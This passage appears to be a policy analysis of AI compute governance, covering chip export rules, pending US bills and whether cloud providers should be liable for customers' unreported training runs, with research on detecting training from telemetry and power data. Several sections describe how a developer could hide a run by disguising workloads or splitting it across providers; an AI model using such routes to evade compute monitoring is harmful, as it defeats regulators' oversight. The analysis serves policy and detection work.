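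The rule otherwise depends on the customer's nationality, but it has an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or posts to show people. Online retailers and social media companies can use the chips for this purpose without triggering the license requirement. A data center that relies on the exception needs some reason to believe that its customer is ranking products and not training a language model, so it has an incentive to find out what the customer is running.

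### How much computing is significant?

The limit is 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), which Commerce uses to rate chips. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. If the chip supports several number formats, the highest result counts. Multiplying by the bit length prevents a chip from getting a higher rating merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers.

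Nvidia's B200, a chip now common in AI data centers, can perform about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 2,250 × 16, or 36,000. A data center can give the listed companies access to up to 333 B200s without exceeding the limit, or about 758 of the older H100s, which have a TPP of about 15,800 each. If D's 50,000 chips were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 790 million, or 66 times the limit.

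TPP doesn't account for how long the chips run, so a customer can stay under the export limit and eventually pass the reporting threshold, or exceed the limit without reaching the threshold. A Chinese company running 333 B200s at 40 percent of their 16-bit peak would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. A company that rented 400 of them for an afternoon would be over the export limit but far below the reporting threshold.

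Dividing the chips among buildings doesn't necessarily keep a provider under the limit. The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company in Norway gives a Chinese customer 200 B200s at each of two linked sites, the chips at each site have a TPP of 7.2 million, but together they reach 14.4 million and exceed the limit. Ordinary cloud companies connect their sites for reliability, so it may be hard to tell which ones count as linked. Morrison Foerster considers the limit and the method of adding up sites important issues for the public comments, which are due in January 2027.

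### When the use changes after delivery

A supplier's duty depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. If the Norwegian company bought its chips in good faith to serve European hospitals, the supplier did not need a license under this rule. Suppose that in 2027 the Norwegian company rents 400 of the chips to a company in Shanghai. Under the rule, this change of use is a new transfer even though the chips haven't moved. Whoever makes the transfer, whether the data center's owner, its operator or someone else, must get a license first, even if they took no part in the original sale.

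This shifts the duty from the supplier to the data center when the data center learns something new, so a supplier that sold the chips honestly is not responsible for what the buyer decides later. It ties liability more closely to what each party knows than Commerce's cloud proposal did, since under that proposal a provider's deadline could start because its reseller knew something.

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies must get a license by February 17, 2027, when the 90-day period ends, or face export restrictions. The wording requires them to hold a license by then, so a data center that applies promptly could still miss the deadline if Commerce is slow.

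It is also unclear what such a data center would have done wrong. It may have bought its chips lawfully and rented them out when Commerce did not treat remote access as an export. Morrison Foerster calls the government's claims about the legal status of these earlier arrangements contestable. Cutting off future shipments is easier to defend than fining a company for past conduct, and it may hurt a data center that needs new chips every year more than a fine would.

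Violating the rule can lead to penalties under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The maximum civil penalty is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Willful violations can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. The rule does not directly require the Shanghai customer to get a license to rent the chips, though Commerce could pursue the customer for causing or aiding someone else's violation.

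The same rule requires licenses for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with American headquarters can avoid that requirement if the party shipping the chips meets certain reporting conditions. These reports cover shipments, so they would help officials find a large cluster in Malaysia, but the officials would still not know whether anybody was training a model on it.

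For chips sold directly to China, Commerce has sometimes placed the customer checks on the buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, replaced a presumption of denial for certain chip licenses with case-by-case review. One condition is a promise that the final recipient will use "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. A Chinese data center may therefore have to screen its own customers to satisfy an American license. If it fails to, the obvious sanction is to block further chip shipments to it, since Commerce could have trouble collecting a fine.

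### How Commerce stopped treating cloud access as harmless

For most of the past two decades, export law did not cover cloud computing services. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that Commerce concluded in January 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations. A data center could therefore let customers in a country use chips remotely even if shipping those chips there required a license.

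Under the 2009 opinion, a customer who used rented machines to create controlled technical data and then sent the data abroad was the exporter, and the cloud company was not. Commerce extended the reasoning in 2011, advising that a cloud company did not need export licenses for foreign employees who could access customers' controlled data on its network. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) cautions that these opinions depended on particular facts and that Commerce never meant them as a complete set of rules for the cloud.

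That approach made sense when the main worry was a blueprint or software leaving the country, since a company that rents out computing power has no reason to know what files its customers produce. The approach works less well when the government wants to control the computing power itself. Someone training a model on American chips in Norway gets most of the benefit of owning them without having to download anything controlled.

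Even before November 2026, there was an exception for the most dangerous uses. In a May 2025 policy statement, Commerce warned that supplying or supporting computing for a Chinese company could require a license if the supplier knew the company would use it to train a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This made training relevant, but only for those purposes, and it again called for a license rather than a notice.

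The November rule attaches the license requirement to the shipment or transfer of the chips and makes later remote use a reason for requiring a license, without declaring remote access itself an export. Wiley's alert finds that the rule narrows the old position considerably but leaves part of it in place. Tying the requirement to shipment or transfer seems to leave out data centers in the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security describes the control as covering data centers "wherever located", but a sale from an American chip company to P's data center in Ohio is not an export, and an in-country transfer means one inside a *foreign* country. The chips stay in Ohio even if P rents them to a company in Shanghai. The bureau's own summary also refers to "overseas" data centers.

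Commerce's 2024 proposal would have applied to the Ohio rental if the Shanghai company was training a covered model. The government now has a rule for Chinese customers of foreign data centers, but no final rule requires American cloud companies to report such customers when they use data centers in the United States.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would let Commerce regulate cloud access directly. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by a vote of 369 to 22. An earlier version passed the House in September 2024 but stalled in the Senate. Latham & Watkins reported in March 2026 that the new bill was pending in the Senate Banking Committee.

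The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), as printed in the Congressional Record, adds "remote access" to the activities that Commerce can control under the 2018 export statute, alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. Remote access means that a foreign person uses a network to access an item under US jurisdiction from a different physical location. The definition covers this access only if the commerce secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. Items under US jurisdiction include everything located in the United States, so Commerce could require a license before P let a Shanghai company use chips in Ohio.

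The bill would impose such a requirement only through Commerce regulations, which would have to specify the chips, the customers and the conditions for a license, and could be broad or narrow. A related Senate bill, S. 3519, refers to training models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or surveillance that undermines human rights. The House version has no such list, though Representative Michael Baumgartner mentioned similar examples in the debate.

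Some less noticed amendments would affect how responsibility is divided. Commerce can already bar violators of the export statute from exporting, and the bill would let it also bar them from remotely accessing controlled items or providing such access. For a cloud company, a ban could be worse than a fine, because renting out chips remotely is its main business. The bill would also extend the statute's prohibition on false statements to those made in connection with obtaining remote access. That prohibition already covers statements that reach Commerce through another person. If a foreign customer lied to P and P repeated the lie in a license application, Commerce would have a clear case against the customer. If P never applied because of the lie, the case would be less clear, much as it was under the 2024 proposal.

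The definition covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but the foreign customer is the one who gets access, and it is hard to see how a customer could negligently train a model on 50,000 rented chips. The drafters may have wanted to cover careless providers, in which case Commerce would have to make that clear in its regulations. Under the bill, the phrase does not lower the state of mind that prosecutors must prove in a criminal case.

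Supporters of the bill have also given data centers an argument against the November rule. Senator Dave McCormick, who sponsored the Senate version, said that Commerce had no authority to require a license for training a model by remotely accessing advanced chips. Commerce can answer that its rule requires a license for the chips, not for remote access to them. A court might accept that more readily for new shipments than for chips that have been in the same building for years.

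The bill would apply only to foreign persons, so even if Congress passes it, D could still train its model on P's chips without a license or a report.

### What the other bills ask of providers

A draft bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer, dated January 11, 2026, comes closer to requiring the provider to report. The bill, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (Gottheimer, 2026), would have Commerce require American cloud providers to verify the identities of their foreign customers. If an entity associated with a "specified foreign entity" is using a provider's service, the provider would have to send the verification to the intelligence agencies and to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American computer networks.

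The draft uses the tax code's definition of a specified foreign entity, which Congress wrote to keep companies connected to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea from claiming clean-energy tax credits. A Canadian D would almost certainly not meet that definition.

The draft's title mentions training AI models, but its operative requirements do not. Use of the cloud service is enough to trigger the notice, with no minimum number of operations or chips. A provider would have to include in its notices a Chinese retailer that rents one small server in Virginia for its website. If a Chinese laboratory rented 50,000 chips, the provider would send officials the same identity verification, and the draft would not require it to say that the laboratory is training a model. Officials looking for large runs would have to find the laboratory among many ordinary businesses.

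Commerce could correct some of this in the regulations, which the draft requires within 180 days. It would also have to decide what happens to a provider that fails to send a notice, because the draft contains no penalty. The draft is stricter about hacking. If Commerce determines that a customer from a specified foreign entity is using an American cloud service for malicious cyber activity, Commerce must bar that customer from the service.

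As of late August 2026, the FRONTIER Act, an AI bill in the House, had not had its committee markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a markup in September and new language on model containment, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Containment means keeping a model from acting outside the systems where it is supposed to run. A containment rule could affect P as the owner of those systems, but it would govern what a model does, and P could comply without telling anyone that D had begun training one. Congress's efforts to pass binding AI safeguards stalled that September.

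The annual defense bill is another possible route, since Congress passes one almost every year and often adds measures that have little to do with the military. In 2025, senators tried to use it to pass the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China, but the final bill omitted it. The act would have placed no duties on cloud companies regarding their customers' training. In early December 2026, lawmakers were again considering stricter chip export controls for the defense bill, but such controls would not by themselves require P to report a run.

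### The American D under each measure

If the American D trains its model on P's chips in Ohio and tells nobody, P has not broken any of these rules merely by failing to report the run. Where the measures call for information about the run itself, only D has to supply it. P could only break rules about its own cluster, its records or its foreign customers.

| Measure and status | Who owes the duty | What triggers it | Who faces a penalty | What remains unreported |
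|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Developer | More than 10^25 operations, or knowledge that the model will pass that number | Developer | Runs for models that will never reach the European market |
| Commerce's September 2024 proposal, abandoned in practice | Developer and cluster owner, each for its own report | A run above 10^26 operations; a cluster above 10^20 operations per second | Whichever one willfully fails to report | A secret run on a cluster below the threshold |
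| California SB 1047, vetoed | Developer and cluster operator | Training a covered model; renting out enough capacity to train one | Both, under different conditions | The start of a run, unless the attorney general asks for records |
| Export rule, in force | Chip supplier, then the data center if the use changes | Access above 12,000,000 TPP for companies from listed countries | Whoever ships or transfers chips without a required license | Every run, since the rule only licenses chips |
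| Remote Access Security Act, passed by the House | Left to Commerce's regulations | Remote access by foreign persons that Commerce decides to control | Violators of those regulations, including cloud companies | Runs by American developers |
| Gottheimer's draft | American cloud provider | Use of its service by an entity associated with a specified foreign entity | Nobody, unless Commerce adds a penalty | Runs by American and most other foreign developers |

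## What can a provider learn about a customer's training run?

Congress could fairly hold a cloud provider liable for failing to report an American developer's training run only if the provider knew about the run or could have found out. The provider already keeps account and billing records and collects many readings from its machines. The developer's code and data would reveal the most, but the provider is not usually allowed to look at them.

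### Account and billing records

Some of P's information about its customers comes only from the customers themselves. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, American cloud companies did not have to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips, and the Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal did not change that. A small customer can invent a name and address, but this is harder for a company spending $144 million, because P's lawyers and credit department have probably dealt with it before the training run starts.

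The billing records of chips and hours are more reliable because P creates them itself. *Governing Through the Cloud*, a 2024 paper by Lennart Heim and seven co-authors, judges that a customer would find this information very hard or impossible to alter.

### Estimating the number of operations

P can use its billing records to estimate how much computation D performed:

operations = chips × peak operations per second × utilization × seconds

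The peak is the fastest a chip can work in theory. Utilization is the fraction of that speed it actually achieves, which is well below 100 percent in large training runs because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Suppose each of D's chips has a peak of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an Nvidia H100, and D achieves 40 percent utilization. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, so the total is:

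50,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 5,184,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26

That is just above the reporting threshold of 10^26. The next table shows how the answer changes with utilization and what each provider would see if D had split the work equally between two providers.

| Utilization | P hosts the whole run | Each of two providers hosts half |
|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 7.8 × 10^25 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| 40 percent | 1.04 × 10^26 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
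| 50 percent | 1.30 × 10^26 | 6.5 × 10^25 |

D's run reaches the threshold at a utilization of about 38.6 percent. The bill is the same at 35 percent or 40 percent, so P could not tell from billing alone whether D owed a report. This uncertainty matters less for bigger runs. If D had rented 250,000 chips for the same 60 days, it would have passed the threshold even at 10 percent utilization, and few companies would pay for that many chips and run them at such low utilization.

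If two providers share the run, each could do the calculation correctly and conclude that no report was due. Half of the chips would have to reach 77 percent utilization to pass the threshold on their own. D might have split the work innocently, because neither provider had 50,000 chips free. P would reach the same wrong conclusion if D had trained for a month on its own machines and then moved the half-finished model to P's.

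P can measure utilization instead of guessing it. AI chips contain counters that record how many instructions they have carried out. P would have to choose the right counter, because the standard "GPU utilization" reading (a GPU is the usual type of AI chip) is only the share of time the chip was busy. That share can be close to 100 percent while the chip performs only 40 percent of the operations it theoretically could.

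The peak speed is also uncertain, because an H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. If D trained with 8-bit numbers at 30 percent of the 8-bit peak, it would perform more than 1.5 × 10^26 operations, while P, assuming 16-bit numbers, would calculate 7.8 × 10^25. Heim and his co-authors estimated that a run of 10^26 operations needs around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, but at 34 percent of the 16-bit peak, that hardware would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations in that time.

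Even a perfect count would give P only the total number of operations D ran on P's machines, which is an upper limit for any single run. If D used 2,000 of the 50,000 chips for a chatbot and trained on the other 48,000, the training run would take 9.95 × 10^25 operations at 40 percent utilization, and D would not have to report it. P therefore also needs to know what the chips were used for.

### What the machines reveal

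Cloud companies monitor their machines to find faults and run them efficiently. Heim and his co-authors interviewed six of these companies and learned that they often already collect data on power use, network traffic and chip activity. The researchers expected a provider to recognize a very large training run from such data, because tens of thousands of chips would work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to or from the internet. A public chatbot, by contrast, constantly exchanges data with its users, and its workload rises and falls with demand.

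Network traffic could also help P count the runs. If all 50,000 chips regularly exchange data, they are probably working on one model. If they form a dozen groups that never communicate with each other, D is more likely to be training a dozen smaller models, none of them reportable.

How much a provider can see depends on what it rents out. In many cloud services, the provider's own software runs between the customer's programs and the hardware, so the provider can read the chips' counters. In a "bare metal" rental, the customer controls all the software on the machines. The provider still controls the network and can measure power use, but it might have to rely on the customer for readings from inside the chips. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current GPUs offer few readings that an outsider can trust, because a capable operator can modify the system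 that produces them.

When Heim and his co-authors wrote, there was promising but limited evidence that software could classify a customer's work. Programs trained on data from more than 3,000 jobs had identified which of ten model designs an AI workload used with 95 percent accuracy. But researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves, on only a few hardware setups. Heim and his co-authors also cautioned that a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

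### How well can software recognize training?

Several research teams tested this more directly in 2026. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) studied a situation close to P's, in which a cloud company monitors a customer renting its chips. They took nine standard readings every second, including power, temperature and memory use, without looking at any code or data. Their 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU included training, chatbots, image generation, scientific simulations and cryptocurrency mining.

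Their software used 30 seconds of readings at a time to classify whether the chip was training a model. It was right 98.2 percent of the time, missing 1.1 percent of the training and mistaking 3.06 percent of other work for training. Accuracy was above 99 percent on types of GPU that the researchers had left out while developing it. The software was less accurate when they deliberately disguised the training.

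These results are encouraging for P, but the largest machines in the test had eight chips. The error rates also apply to 30-second samples, not to whole customers. A single chip running a chatbot for 60 days would produce 172,800 samples, and at the average error rate the software would mislabel more than 5,000 of them as training. P would need a rule for how long the signs of training must last before anyone investigates. If the errors are concentrated in certain kinds of work, P might also repeatedly flag lawful customers who do that work.

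A provider that uses a sensor outside the chip does not have to rely on readings that the customer's software could falsify. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for language models it had not encountered. The clearest sign of training was the brief moment when the chip updated the model's weights, which does not happen when a chatbot answers a question. P owns its hardware and could install such probes, but fitting one to each of 50,000 chips would take a lot of work, so it would probably check a sample.

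A provider could also ask what a customer plans to run and then watch for anything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of such monitoring. Software recorded the electric current of an H200 GPU that was idle or running a finished model, then raised an alarm whenever the current looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The method can fail if the initial recording is incomplete or includes training.

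Kimpson's model had only 168 million weights, far fewer than the models a reporting law would target. The false alarms could also be a serious problem at P's scale. If each of 50,000 chips independently produced one false alarm every 8.8 hours, P would receive about 5,700 an hour. P would have to combine results from many chips before acting on them.

P might be able to detect training by measuring the power use of the whole data center, without monitoring individual chips. In ordinary large-scale training, thousands of chips calculate together, pause to exchange results, and start again, so their combined power use rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tests a method for finding this rhythm in simulated data. From five minutes of readings, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs that nobody was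 trying to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. When readings were combined over a full day, it produced three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, so an ordinary electricity meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would miss the rhythm. Some lawful work could also set off the detector, such as a group of servers that only process users' prompts, or a large batch of tests on a finished model. No one has yet shown that the method works this well in a real data center.

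None of these methods determines whether a run has passed 10^26 operations. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026), by the same three researchers, examines that problem and calculates an upper limit on hidden computation from power readings. In their study of data centers, Kimpson and colleagues describe such limits as weak against an operator trying to hide its work. P could therefore know that D was training a model and still be unsure whether D owed a report.

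If D trained a model in the ordinary way and didn't try to hide it, P could probably have discovered the run within days by combining its billing records with readings from its network and chips. This judgment is based on small experiments and simulations, none of which involved a real cluster of 50,000 chips.

### Reinforcement learning and mixed workloads

Developers now do much of their training through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the weights to make successful behavior more likely. Generating the attempts uses the chips in much the same way as answering users' questions, so most of a training run may look to the provider like a chatbot serving many users.

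Suppose 40,000 of D's chips generate attempts and 10,000 update the weights, all at 40 percent utilization. The updates take about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, and the updates and attempts together take 1.04 × 10^26. Whether D has to report the run depends on whether the statute counts the operations used to generate attempts. If it does, P would also have to recognize that the two groups of chips are working on the same model. The detectors built by Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson might not help much, because their experiments used more conventional training.

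A developer can also train and serve a model on the same chips, for instance by answering users during the day and training at night. P's total would then include both, and P would have to estimate how much of it was training. If D continually updates its model with user feedback, even D may struggle to tell when one training run ends and the next begins. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the distinction between training a model and using it may stop being a reliable basis for regulation.

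### Training in several places

Chips in an ordinary training run exchange so much data that developers usually keep them in one place. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses DiLoCo, a training method that needs much less communication. Separate groups of chips train copies of the model and share their progress only occasionally, for example every 100 steps, so the groups could be in different data centers.

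If P owns both data centers, it can add up D's use from its own records, but if two companies own them, each sees only its own half. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that such runs could still be identified if providers reported large jobs to each other or to a central body. They assume that fewer than ten companies can host the largest runs, which would keep the number of records manageable. They acknowledge that such reporting only partly exists. Competing cloud companies may also hesitate to exchange customer information because it is commercially sensitive and sharing it could raise antitrust problems.

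Heim and his co-authors expected the size of future models to make splitting a run among providers difficult. A developer whose run is ten times the threshold would need more than ten providers for each to remain below it, and few companies have enough chips. This is a good argument about very large runs, but D's run exceeds the threshold by only 4 percent, so two providers are enough.

P could not discover the total without information from the other provider, however carefully P monitored its own machines. A law that penalized P for missing such a run would effectively hold P responsible for another company's records.

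### Code and data that P may not read

P could answer most of these questions by reading D's code, data and training settings. But cloud companies generally design their services so that they can't inspect or keep this material. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, they access customers' data without permission only to keep their systems working or when the law compels them. D has good reason to insist on this, because its training methods are valuable trade secrets and P may be developing competing models.

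Confidential computing might eventually let D prove particular facts, such as how much computation a run used, without handing over its code. Some modern chips have a protected area that can confirm something about a program to an outsider while keeping the rest secret. In 2024, Heim and his co-authors considered this promising but noted that nobody had fully tested such checks in commercial use. Until the checks work reliably, P will usually have to ask D for this information.

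### What each company could truthfully certify

D knows why it rented the chips, and it can calculate the size of the run without knowing their speed or utilization. Under a rule of thumb that Seferis and Fist use, training a standard language model takes about six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. A model with one trillion weights, trained on 17.3 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, regardless of how many providers share the work.

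The developer also has limited knowledge. It can give planned dates and totals before training, but these may change. It may also be unsure what to count, for example if a hardware failure forces it to repeat a week of training. Clear government instructions on what to count would solve the second problem.

The table shows what each company could honestly put its name to.

| Fact | P | D |
|---|---|---|
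| Identity | Which documents it checked, and when | Who it is and who owns it |
| Chips and dates | The chips it supplied and the hours it billed | The chips it used at every provider and in its own data centers |
| Operations | An upper limit for its own machines, or an estimate with the utilization it assumed | The total for the run |
| Purpose | What D told it, and whether its own readings were consistent with that | Whether it was training a model, and why |
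| Model design and training data | Nothing, unless D agreed to an inspection | The design it chose and the data it used |
| Test results | Nothing beyond having received D's results | The tests it has carried out and their results |

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have made the provider certify the developer's answers along with its own. The provider should not have to vouch for facts that are the developer's to report. It also could not truthfully certify that the developer had no reportable run, since the developer might have done part of the training elsewhere. The provider could certify only that its own records and measurements showed no sign of a reportable run, and describe the checks it had made.

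With separate statements, officials could still compare the two companies' accounts. Suppose D reports that it performed only 4 × 10^25 operations on P's machines. For 50,000 chips running for 60 days, that is a utilization of about 15 percent. If P's counters show 40 percent, D has either miscounted, also used the chips for something else, or lied, and officials would know to ask D about the remaining 6.4 × 10^25 operations.

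## When does it make sense to hold the provider liable for the developer's failure?

The developer knows far more about its training run than the provider does. It could report the run by filling in a form, while the provider might have to investigate its customer first. The simplest law would therefore penalize the developer and leave the provider alone. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when a law should also penalize someone who might have been able to prevent misconduct but was not its main author or beneficiary. One version, which he called gatekeeper liability, applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, as an accountant can by refusing to approve false accounts.

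The provider can refuse to cooperate by switching off the developer's chips. This is an odd response to a missing report, because the training is legal and stopping it doesn't give officials the information they wanted. The provider could do more good by reporting the run to officials, or by withholding the chips until the developer shows that it has filed. But requiring proof of filing only helps if the developer admits that it is planning a reportable run. If the developer says it is running a chatbot, the provider has to either believe it or check.

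Kraakman thought gatekeeper liability made sense under four conditions:

- practicable penalties on the wrongdoer cannot deter serious misconduct
- gatekeepers have too little reason of their own to prevent it
- gatekeepers can prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and wherever else it could go
- legal rules can induce gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost

### Is a penalty on the developer enough?

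If every wrongdoer were rational and could pay, penalties on third parties would be mostly unnecessary, according to Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*. A developer that cares only about money will report its run if:

chance of detection × penalty > gain from silence

Suppose D would gain $50 million by keeping its run secret, perhaps because officials' questions would delay a product and let a rival overtake D. If D expects the government to discover one in five unreported runs, the penalty has to be at least $250 million to deter D, since 20 percent of $250 million is $50 million. Congress could set the penalty at $300 million, and if D can pay that much, Congress doesn't need P's help.

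This is a good reason to try larger penalties on developers before involving anyone else. The biggest American developers could pay a $300 million penalty, and Congress has hardly tested what threatening one would achieve. At a 20 percent chance of detection, the $10,000 maximum fine in Commerce's abandoned September 2024 rule would cost a developer only $2,000 on average.

The calculation changes if D can't pay. Suppose D has spent most of its money on the run, and the government could collect only $100 million. The expected penalty is then $20 million, however large the statutory penalty, and D stays silent. The government would have to discover at least half of all unreported runs to change D's mind. D might have arranged this deliberately by putting the run in a subsidiary that owns little except its contract with P. Congress could make parent companies liable for such subsidiaries, but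 that helps only if the parent has money.

Prison is an imperfect substitute. Arlen and Kraakman point out that it is expensive and that governments may be unwilling to punish a relatively minor crime with a long sentence just because they rarely detect it. Most judges would probably consider failing to report a lawful training run a minor crime.

If the developer is abroad, the government may be unable to collect anything or put anyone in prison. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) cites a case in which American prosecutors dropped charges against a Russian company because it faced "no exposure to meaningful punishment in the event of a conviction". The government could still threaten to stop a foreign developer from renting more American chips, but that threat is weak against a developer that needs the chips for only one run.

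P could help in both situations. If its reports raised the chance of detection from 20 to 60 percent, the expected penalty for a developer with $100 million would rise to $60 million, more than the developer gains by not reporting. The penalty would still not deter a foreign developer with no assets to collect, but officials would learn about the run from P's report.

Congress could also raise the chance of detection without relying on providers, by offering cash rewards to employees of D who disclose an unreported run. American securities law offers such rewards to people who report insider trading. An engineer at D already knows what P would have to work out from its meters, so rewards might be cheaper than monitoring, at least for runs that involve many people.

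### Would the provider report anyway?

P has a commercial reason to stay silent. Suppose it makes a 10 percent profit, or $14.4 million, on D's $144 million contract, and reporting D would create a 50 percent chance of losing another contract of the same size. Silence is then worth $7.2 million to P. At a 20 percent chance of detection, any penalty above $36 million would persuade P to report, while D would need to face a penalty of $250 million. Gatekeeper liability is attractive partly because a provider usually gains much less from secrecy than the developer does, so a smaller penalty can change its behavior.

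The advantage shrinks if P has invested in D. With a 20 percent stake, P would also receive $10 million of D's $50 million gain. Silence would then be worth $17.2 million to P, and the penalty would have to exceed $86 million. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) describes more generally how strong bonds with a client can lead gatekeepers to go along with its wrongdoing. The article favors making gatekeepers act early in a transaction, at a lower threshold, and pass what they have noticed to a regulator with access to more expertise. An early report would have the advantage of coming before an investor had committed more money to the run.

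Market pressure might partly substitute for a penalty. Spier and Van Loo argue that online platforms have some reason to protect their own users, who might otherwise leave, but too little reason to protect bystanders. Most of the people who would benefit from a report on D's run are bystanders to D's contract with P. They don't rent chips from P, so they can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

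The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, is more optimistic about informal enforcement. It observes that internet service providers warn customers about malware infections even though the law protects the providers from liability and the warnings cost them money. It concludes that this informal system probably works better than making providers pay for the damage from attacks. The comparison is limited, though, because malware can spread to other networks, whose operators then have a reason to complain, while an unreported training run causes no such trouble for the other companies P deals with.

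Congress could also pay P for its reports. Arlen and Kraakman doubt that paying companies to police misconduct is a good idea, partly because a company might encourage the misconduct so that it profits twice. P could accept a suspicious customer, collect $144 million in rent and then claim the reward.

### Could the developer go elsewhere?

The few largest providers are fairly good gatekeepers for very large rented runs. A gatekeeper is of little use if the wrongdoer can easily go around it, but few companies can rent out 50,000 advanced chips at once. If they all have the same duty to report, D gains little by switching between them, and P risks less business by reporting D. P could also probably recognize an ordinary run within days if nobody tries to hide it.

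D could avoid them by buying its own chips, but at an assumed $30,000 each, 50,000 chips would cost $1.5 billion. D is unlikely to spend that much to protect a $50 million secret. It is more likely to look for a foreign provider that American law doesn't reach, or to divide the run.

Small providers are less useful as gatekeepers. A company with 5,000 similar chips would need 600 days to complete D's run, so it is unlikely to host a reportable run by itself. If D divided the run among ten such companies, none of them could tell from its own records that a report was due.

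A small provider, like the developer, may be unable to pay. A $36 million penalty deters a cloud company worth $20 million no more than a $20 million penalty would. The problem is worse if the provider depends on one large customer, because reporting that customer could put the provider out of business anyway.

A duty based on how many chips a provider rents to one customer would fit these facts better than a duty on every cloud company. It would cover a medium-sized company that rents nearly all its machines to D, but not a larger one with thousands of small customers. It would still miss a training run split into small enough pieces.

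### Who pays for the provider's liability?

Even a reliable gatekeeper can be too expensive to use. Hamdani (2003) argued in *Gatekeeper Liability* that when lawmakers expand gatekeepers' liability, gatekeepers raise their prices to cover the penalties they expect to pay. If some clients intend to break the law and others don't, the higher prices may drive away only the law-abiding ones.

Suppose P has 100 customers the size of D, ten of which are each hiding a reportable run. P is strictly liable for each hidden run the government discovers, and the penalty is $288 million, the maximum P would have faced for the Canadian D's run under Commerce's cloud proposal. If the government discovers one in five of the hidden runs, P expects to pay two penalties, or $576 million. P can't identify the ten customers, so it adds $5.76 million, or 4 percent, to each customer's bill.

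A developer that gains $50 million from secrecy will pay the surcharge. Some honest customers will instead rent from a foreign provider or buy their own chips. If 40 of them leave, the surcharge for the remaining 60 customers rises to $9.6 million, which may drive away more. P would have fewer customers, and a larger share of them would be developers that gain from secrecy.

The example assumes that one customer in ten is hiding a run, which is probably far too many. If only one of the 100 customers were hiding a run, the surcharge would be $576,000, or 0.4 percent of the bill, and hardly anyone would leave because of it. Hamdani's objection is therefore strongest if hidden runs are common or penalties are very large.

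He also recognized that liability gives gatekeepers a reason to monitor their clients and stop misconduct, so the price increase has to be weighed against that benefit. A negligence rule makes the comparison easier, because a careful provider only has to recover the cost of taking care. If proper checks cost P $10 million a year, each of its 100 customers would pay $100,000. Besides raising prices, liability might lead P to turn away some lawful customers.

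### How strict liability can discourage monitoring

Spier and Van Loo see more merit in strict liability, because courts would not have to decide what a reasonable platform would have done, which is hard when monitoring technology is changing quickly. They also expect it to bring more lawsuits, because victims could sue without showing that a platform was careless. This would be less of a concern for training runs, since an agency would presumably bring the cases and there would be few of them.

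But strict liability can make it safer for a company not to know what is happening. Arlen and Kraakman show this with a company whose employees might commit fraud. If the company doesn't monitor them, five commit fraud and the government detects each fraud with a probability of one in five. If the company does monitor them, only three commit fraud, but the government detects each one with a probability of one in two, because it can obtain what the monitoring found. The company pays a fixed penalty, F, for every fraud that the government detects:

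- without monitoring, 5 × 1/5 × F = F
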